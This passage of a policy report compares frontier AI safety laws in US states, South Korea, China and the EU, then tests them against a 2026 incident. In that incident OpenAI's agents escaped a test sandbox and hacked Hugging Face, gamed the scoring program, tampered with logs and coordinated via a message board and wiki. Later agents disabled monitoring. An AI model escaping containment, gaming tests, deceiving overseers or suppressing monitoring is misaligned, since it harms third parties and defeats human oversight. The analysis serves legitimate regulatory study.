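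Congress could override the states, but it has been reluctant. In 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill. In June 2026, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan published a draft that combined new federal duties with a three-year freeze on state rules about building AI. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that the proposal used almost the same definition of catastrophic risk as SB 53. The draft would have required large developers to undergo an audit every six months and allowed fines of up to $1 million per violation per day.

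The safety provisions became a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July. As introduced, it would stop states from imposing new duties on developers to disclose risks, undergo outside audits or report incidents. After the Democrats won both houses in the November elections, Trahan began to rewrite it. Her version would override only state laws that are weaker than the federal one. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), it would also require disclosure and audits of recursive self-improvement. Volker Türk had asked for limits on the practice, but her version apparently would not set any. Obernolte had not accepted the changes by 1 December.

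A bill from July went further than any of this. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of AI systems capable of "catastrophic harm", and its sponsors cited the attack on Hugging Face, according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*.

Bills that haven't passed when the new Congress meets in January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to introduce them again. The Democrats will have 56 of the 100 senators, but most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, and Trump can veto whatever passes. A federal safety law therefore needs substantial Republican support. The Senate numbers also make it unlikely that Congress will simply abolish the state laws.

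### The patchwork objection

Companies and the White House mainly object that each state will write its own rules. David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, warned of "a growing patchwork of 50 different state regulatory regimes" that would slow innovation and endanger America's lead, according to AP's *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations* (2026). In *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026), Matt Schruers, who heads a technology industry association, says that varying definitions create uncertainty and that small firms suffer most. His example is online safety laws that require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information they may collect to do it.

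The three frontier safety laws do not conflict in a way that could leave a company unable to obey them all. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls them "substantially harmonized" and describes them as a de facto national standard. A developer that reports every incident within 72 hours meets the ordinary deadlines in all three states, and one thorough framework should satisfy all three laws. The extra cost comes mostly from sending the same report to several offices, which a company with more than $500 million in revenue can afford. Small firms have hardly any of these duties.

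Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, wrote in *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist* (Butler, 2025) that there was no evidence that companies were unable to comply with existing laws. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, thinks states can usefully test different approaches. He accepts that the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, but objects to a three-year freeze because "three years is a lifetime in AI".

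The objection may become stronger with time. California's technology department must recommend every year whether to change the definition of a frontier model, and New York's new office can write its own rules, so in five years the three laws might cover different companies. A federal minimum of the kind Trahan proposes would not prevent that, because states could still add different requirements. A single strict federal law would prevent it, but none yet has the votes to pass. Until one does, removing the state laws would leave the voluntary accord as the main constraint on what American developers do at home.

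### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Like SB 53, it applies extra safety duties to models trained with at least 10^26 operations, a threshold set in the government's enforcement decree. The duties apply only if the system also meets the decree's other conditions, which include using the most advanced technology and having the potential to seriously affect people's lives, safety or basic rights.

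Under Article 32, the developer of a covered system must identify, assess and reduce the system's risks throughout its life. It must also have a process for monitoring and responding to safety incidents, and submit the results to the science ministry. Officials therefore receive an account of what the company has done, which is more than a published plan would give them. But the act does not define catastrophe or mention loss of control or weapons of mass destruction. Much of the rest concerns "high-impact" uses, such as hiring, lending, medical devices and the water supply, and the labelling of AI-generated content.

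The maximum fine is 30 million won, or roughly $20,000. If a company neglects its duties under Article 32, the ministry must first order it to stop or correct the breach, and can impose the fine only if the company disobeys. The government also promised not to impose fines for at least the first year, so that companies could adapt. Even after that, the fine is too small to deter a frontier developer, although one that wants to sell to Korean hospitals and ministries may not want to be seen defying an order.

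The act also covers foreign companies whose systems affect Korean users, and the larger ones must appoint a representative in South Korea. Having a local representative makes it easier to deliver an order to a developer in California, but no easier to inspect the developer's laboratory.

### China's rules and its safety governance framework

China has regulated AI services for longer than the United States, mainly to control information. Its interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require providers to prevent content that threatens state power or national unity, as well as discrimination and false information. A service that could influence public opinion needs a security assessment, and its provider must register the algorithm with the authorities. In practice, the authorities can keep a chatbot off the market, which no American regulator can do.

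Under the technical standard for these assessments, the provider draws at least 300 questions from a bank of questions that the model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95 per cent of them. The questions mostly concern political and other illegal content, so a model could pass even if it were able to escape from a test environment. The measures also exempt research and development that a company does not offer to the public, so they do not cover the laboratory, where loss of control may first occur.

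Since November 2025, companies that operate networks in China have had to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities, usually within four hours, or within one hour for critical infrastructure. If an AI agent broke into a Chinese power company, the company would have to report it. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law that took effect in January 2026 added the law's first mention of AI. It calls for better monitoring and assessment of AI's risks but adds no detailed duties for frontier developers.

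Chinese officials address extreme risk in the AI Safety Governance Framework, which a national standards committee published in September 2024 and revised a year later. The framework describes AI systems that might obtain outside resources on their own, copy themselves, seek power and compete with humans for control. The revised version includes preventing loss of control among its basic principles and refers to risks that threaten the survival and development of humanity. It also discusses the misuse of AI to obtain knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Among other precautions, it recommends ways for humans to intervene and stop a system in an emergency.

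The framework is guidance, and a company that ignores it breaks no law. It still matters because Chinese regulators often turn guidance into technical standards, which they then use to decide whether to approve a service. They have not yet done so for loss of control in the way they have for political content.

### Which texts name extreme risk

| Text | Extreme risk | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
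| SB 53 | Defines catastrophic risk, including through loss of control | In force |
| RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315 | Cover catastrophic risk, much as SB 53 does | In effect from January 2027; Illinois audits from 2028 |
| SB 813 and AB 1405 | Concern the quality of AI assessments and audits in general | Signed; SB 813 in effect from January 2027 |
| White House accord | Names cyber, biological and chemical threats and unintended hacking, with no threshold | Voluntary |
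| FRONTIER Act | Covers catastrophic risk | Bill, under revision |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Names risks to life, safety and rights, but no catastrophe | In force, with a grace period for fines |
| China's generative AI measures | Concern content, discrimination and false information | In force |
| China's safety governance framework | Names loss of control and threats to humanity's survival | Guidance |

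The Chinese framework, which is not binding, is the only one of these texts that comes close to naming existential risk in the strict sense. The American laws instead define the harms they cover by deaths and dollar losses, so legislators who consider extinction far-fetched can still vote for a rule about 50 deaths. But officials will learn of an existential danger only if it first appears as a reportable incident, and in California loss of control is reportable only if it has hurt someone.

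## The duties compared, and tested on one incident

By December 2026, developers of frontier models had legal duties in Europe and California to assess risks, protect their models and report certain incidents. They still decided almost entirely for themselves whether to stop or slow down. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is a good test of these rules, because OpenAI's agents carried it out during an internal test, mostly using a model the company had never released. An official in California said that OpenAI did not have to report it, and it is arguable whether the EU's AI Act required a report. When California sued OpenAI in November, it relied on older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance.

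### Seven duties side by side

The table gives the strongest form of each duty in December 2026. The last column combines the laws of California, New York and Illinois, but only California's is already in force.

| Duty | UN appeals | Company pledges | EU law | US state law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment before release | Appeal | Pledge | Legal duty | Legal duty to follow the company's own plan |
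| A point at which to stop | Appeal, mostly to states | Pledge, at a threshold the company sets | Pledge, in the code of practice | Absent, unless the company's plan has one |
| Independent verification | Appeal | Pledge | Pledge, in the code of practice | Legal duty in Illinois from 2028 |
| Incident reporting | Appeal | Pledge, with no deadline | Legal duty | Legal duty, mostly after someone is hurt |
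| Security of models | Appeal, in general terms | Pledge | Legal duty | Legal duty to follow the company's own plan |
| Rules for internal use | Appeal | Pledge | Legal duty, but arguable before release | Legal duty |
| Pausing or pacing | Appeal | Pledge, often weakened | Absent | Absent |

The UN column lists only one kind of obligation because nobody who speaks for the UN can create any other kind for a company. Companies have promised something under every heading, which is easier when they decide what the promise requires. But according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause.

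The laws mostly require a company to gather information, record it and keep its models secure. The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act regulated uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, and legislators added rules for general-purpose models during the negotiations (Uuk, 2026, *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*). The legislators left the details, including the EU's only rule about when to stop, to a code of practice that companies can decline to sign.

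A duty to stop is harder to write than a duty to report. A court can check the regulator's records to see whether a company filed a report. But to penalise a company for continuing to train a model, the court would have to decide that the model was too dangerous, and experts have no agreed way to measure that. Companies also have more reason to resist a pause, because a report may take a few days of staff time, while a developer that pauses for six months could lose its lead.

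Illinois is the exception on verification because it will require outside audits. EU law is stricter than state law on most other points, but state law goes further on internal use. California's statute expressly covers models that a company uses only internally, while lawyers still disagree about whether the AI Act does.

The table omits authorities' powers. The Commission can restrict or withdraw a model in Europe, and an American court can order a company to change its practices. Either could stop a developer, even though no law specifies when a developer must stop on its own.

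### Existential language and binding force

The texts that refer most plainly to existential risk are the least binding. Volker Türk's speech and António Guterres's remarks in September 2026 were appeals, and the Chinese framework that refers to humanity's survival is guidance. None of the laws in the table mentions human extinction.

The General Assembly's 2024 texts, the Seoul commitments and the Paris Call all avoid the word "existential", but none of them legally binds companies.

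Binding texts differ in how precisely they define the harm they cover. California's SB 53 measures it in deaths, serious injuries and dollars. The AI Act sets a precise threshold for computing power but defines harm very broadly. A precise threshold of harm is easy for a judge to apply, but it can exclude an early warning in which nobody was hurt. A broad definition can include that warning, but the company can dispute whether it does.

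Officials and legislators also choose their words for different purposes. A UN official who cannot make law has to persuade people, and the worst possible outcome gets the most attention. A legislator needs a majority and a definition that a court can use. A rule against losing control of AI agents can reduce the risk of extinction without mentioning it. Whether it does depends on how early the rule applies, and the Hugging Face incident happened very early.

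### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems. To measure their full ability, it switched off the filters that normally stop them from doing so and confined them to an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. Some agents got out and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to find the answers to the test. According to KQED, the models "were told to hack" but not to break into another company.

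Hugging Face's investigators recovered about 17,600 actions by the agents between 9 and 13 July, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. The agents were active inside its systems for about two and a half days. The only customer content they reached was five datasets that seemed connected to tests of hacking skills. Hugging Face stopped the attack on its own and disclosed it on 16 July.

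OpenAI identified its own agents as the attackers on 20 July and announced this the next day. Willison (2026) recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that, after an internal investigation, OpenAI had asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

Two reports followed on 26 August. In its own summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI attributes the incident mainly to a research model for internal use, comparable in scale to its GPT-5.6 Sol. It calls the incident a failure of alignment as much as of security, and traces the behaviour to May, as CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports. Staff missed or failed to act on several warning signs, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI also concluded that the safeguards on its public products would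 have flagged the incident as unsafe. That is reassuring about the products, but it means OpenAI did not use a working control in its most dangerous test.

The research organisations METR and Redwood Research wrote the other report. About 1,200 agents in separate test environments found an unauthorised message board, and 700 of them joined the attack, according to Mission Local. Summarising the findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Greenblatt (2026) says that the agents worked out a general way to cheat on the test within four hours. They then spent days trying to make the scoring program accept their cheating, and also tried to tamper with logs.

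The investigation was independent but small. Three people worked at OpenAI for a total of six days, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI asked them to look only at events from 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). This left out the weeks when the behaviour developed. From 11 May to 2 July, for example, agents that identified themselves as OpenAI systems used a German wiki for software developers as a notice board. Four outside researchers attributed 14,666 edits to 3,103 agents, according to ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI* (2026).

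Nobody was physically hurt, and the known damage was limited and reversible, so the incident was not a catastrophe, let alone an existential disaster. It matters because the developer did not notice in time what its agents were doing, and more capable agents could do more harm before anyone noticed.

### Whether the laws covered an unreleased model

SB 53 clearly covers frontier models before release. No account of the case suggests that OpenAI's models fall below the law's computing threshold. OpenAI therefore had to publish and follow a plan for the risks of using its models internally.

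It is arguable whether the AI Act covers the incident, because the Act has an exemption for research. In *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, Andrš (2026) warns companies that the Act may still apply to a model they never release.

The Commission has a better case over GPT-5.6 Sol than over the research model, the other model OpenAI was testing. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI had not released one of the two, which implies that GPT-5.6 Sol was already public. If OpenAI sold it in Europe, the duty to manage its risks applied in July. OpenAI could reply that nobody could buy the version it tested, which had its filters switched off, and that the research model caused most of the damage.

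Several other texts clearly did not apply. The New York and Illinois laws take effect in January 2027, the Council of Europe's AI Convention was not in force, and companies signed the White House accord and the Paris Call after the incident. OpenAI had signed the Seoul commitments, which ask companies to assess risks before release. It was making such an assessment when the agents escaped, so a company can cause an incident while keeping that commitment.

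### Whether OpenAI had to report the incident

Jonathan Snow, an official at California's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local. His statement is not a court ruling, but the state would find it awkward to penalise a company for not sending his office a report that he said the law did not require.

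Three of the four kinds of reportable incident clearly do not apply, because they require actual harm such as death or injury. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) thought the break-in might meet some of the conditions for this kind, but found it much less clear that it met all of them.

The duty to report applies only if a model uses deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring. When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, the public did not know whether the agents had tried to hide anything. The August findings strengthen the case for a duty to report, because tampering with a log is an attempt to mislead whoever reads it. OpenAI could still argue that the agents were trying to fool a scoring program, which is not a safety control.

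The deception must also occur outside an evaluation designed to provoke it. KQED reads the statute as excluding the kind of test OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read the exclusion more narrowly, which fits the wording better because OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking rather than to provoke deception.

The hardest condition to meet is a materially higher catastrophic risk. The agents carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evaded their developer's control, and both acts are in the statute's definition of such a risk. But the statute also requires a foreseeable risk of casualties or damage above its threshold. California could argue that agents able to break into Hugging Face could also break into a hospital network. OpenAI could reply that the agents were trying to get test answers and had no reason to attack a hospital. OpenAI therefore arguably had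 a duty to report under SB 53, but the better reading is that it did not.

A later discovery may fit the statute better. In October, OpenAI reported that agents it had deployed internally could disable monitoring and suppress its alerts, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Those agents were apparently in ordinary use, so the exclusion for evaluations would probably not help OpenAI. The state would still have to show a higher catastrophic risk.

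Even a compulsory report might have revealed little. Arnold and Llerena point out that the state laws require little more than a date and a short summary, and the California Legislature exempted the reports from the state's public records law. OpenAI's voluntary report, by contrast, is 37 pages long.

The duty to report is also arguable in Europe, but the case for it is stronger there. The break-in does not easily fit the AI Act's definition of a serious incident, which does not name cybersecurity breaches (quoted in DLA Piper, 2025). But the code of practice, which OpenAI signed, covers serious breaches. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that this incident was reportable but future ones may not be.

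OpenAI's other reporting decisions don't make the boundary clearer. It sent the Commission an incident report about the German wiki, where the agents mostly left each other notes, according to ABC Color. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that the company filed no formal report on an incident involving RubyGems, a software code repository, and that the Act is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be to require a report. A cautious company could report every doubtful case, since the Commission has said that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

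### When the deadlines began and who had to be told

If OpenAI had a duty to report, the deadline depended on when it knew enough. The table shows the deadline counted from Hugging Face's disclosure and from the day OpenAI identified its agents.

| Rule | Counted from 16 July | Counted from 20 July |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice, 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach | 21 July | 25 July |
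| SB 53, 15 days | 31 July | 4 August |
| New York and Illinois, 72 hours, if already in force | 19 July | 23 July |

Under the EU code, the period clearly starts on 20 July, when OpenAI learned that its models were involved, unless someone there knew earlier. California's 15 days start when the incident is discovered, and that date is more open to argument because it depends on what counts as the incident. If the incident is the break-in, the natural date is again 20 July. If it is the agents' deception of OpenAI, the period arguably began when staff first recognised that behaviour, which may have been weeks earlier.

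OpenAI seems to have told the Commission in time. Commission officials said on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had informed them of their incidents before these became public (*EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, The Indian Express). In OpenAI's case, "before" must refer to its own announcement on 21 July, because it had not identified its agents when Hugging Face made the incident public. It is arguable whether an informal briefing counts as the report the Act requires.

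The developer would have reported the incident in Europe to the AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities, and in California to the Office of Emergency Services. Neither reporting duty requires a developer to warn the victim. But California law requires hacked companies to disclose data breaches, as KQED notes. The victim of an AI agent may therefore have to tell the public about a break-in while the agent's developer does not.

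### What OpenAI could have to pay

In Europe, a fine could reach 3 per cent of OpenAI's worldwide turnover. But the Commission could not fine anyone until 2 August, about three weeks after the break-in, although the duties had already applied for a year (Soares, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, 2026). Whether it can punish conduct from July is arguable. It would have a stronger case against a failure that continued into August, such as an inadequate risk assessment. Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam expects more corrective orders than large fines in the first year, and thinks an order to stop using a system could hurt a company more than a fine (Help Net Security, *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU*, 2026).

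News accounts of California's lawsuit mention no claim under SB 53, which allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Attorney General Rob Bonta instead asks for $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, IBTimes UK reports. OpenAI could easily afford the total whether the court treated each of 80 alleged incidents as one violation ($400,000) or counted each of the 700 agents in the attack separately ($3.5 million for the break-in).

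The other remedies could cost OpenAI much more. According to the Associated Press, Bonta wants a judge to order the company to change its practices and give up any profits from risky ones. Under the older laws, he can also argue that OpenAI endangered and misled the public, and he wouldn't have to prove a risk of 50 deaths.

Criminal law fits the case poorly because the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, generally requires a person to act knowingly or intentionally. OpenAI told its models to attack systems inside a test, and no published evidence suggests that anyone there wanted them to attack Hugging Face. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute told KQED that if a foreign state had done the same thing deliberately, it would probably have violated the act.

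### What regulators have done

The Commission had sent requests for information but had announced no finding against OpenAI by December. Constantin reports that one question was whether developers run their models in environments the models cannot break out of. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that more than 30 companies received separate requests about copyright and training data. The number of companies is therefore weak evidence of how widely the Commission was investigating escaped agents.

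The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, in force since 10 August, sets out how developers must give the Commission technical access when it runs its own evaluation of a model. There are no reports that the Commission has used this power on OpenAI's models.

American officials went from demanding transparency to filing a lawsuit in about three months. In August, Pennsylvania joined a coalition of 15 states that demanded more transparency from OpenAI, according to City & State PA (2026). The Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* says that OpenAI had "released" an experimental model. This is wrong, and the error matters because several legal duties begin only with a release. Bonta opened a formal investigation in September and served a subpoena on 1 October, according to the California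 Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). He sued on 16 November.

*California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (Lecher, 2026) reports that Bonta called the incident "entirely foreseeable". The complaint alleges that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of agents more than 80 times in tests, but had made only 27 of these cases public. It does not allege 80 successful attacks. It also describes a training run on 20 September in which an agent got out after OpenAI had strengthened its security. OpenAI allegedly noticed within minutes, but the run continued for two hours until people intervened. No court has tested these claims. OpenAI says that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem every major developer has found, and that it has made an "extensive and transparent effort" to deal with it.

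OpenAI and state senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, have both asked for more than the law requires. OpenAI wants California to strengthen it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. In September, Wiener joined legislators from New York and Illinois in calling on companies to agree on a safety pact, as KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) reports. A pact would be another pledge, but companies could sign it without waiting for the next legislative session.

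### What the UN appeals would have added

Türk sent his letter two months after the break-in, and it is not legally binding. But if the United States had already made his requests law, several things would have gone differently.

OpenAI would have had to report serious incidents in testing, presumably even if nobody was hurt. That duty would have covered the break-in without any argument about deception or the number of possible deaths. Guterres's request for transparency about near misses would have applied even earlier. If OpenAI had reported the warning signs in May and June, officials could have asked about its test environment before the agents reached Hugging Face.

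Türk also wanted independent experts to have access to test environments. Those experts might have objected to a test that combined strong hacking skills, reduced safeguards and weak isolation. This is the request most likely to have prevented the incident, although they could have missed the same weakness OpenAI's engineers missed. His proposed limit on recursive self-improvement would have made no difference, because OpenAI was testing its models' ability to hack.

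The largest difference would have been in the investigation. Türk asked for an independent body that can start immediately and has full access, whereas OpenAI chose its investigators and the period they examined. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR has since said that a thorough inquiry would need investigators who can run the models themselves, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour.

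The California lawsuit may provide part of this, because the state can demand internal documents and question employees under oath. But the court could take years to reach a judgment, and by then OpenAI will probably have replaced the models involved several times.
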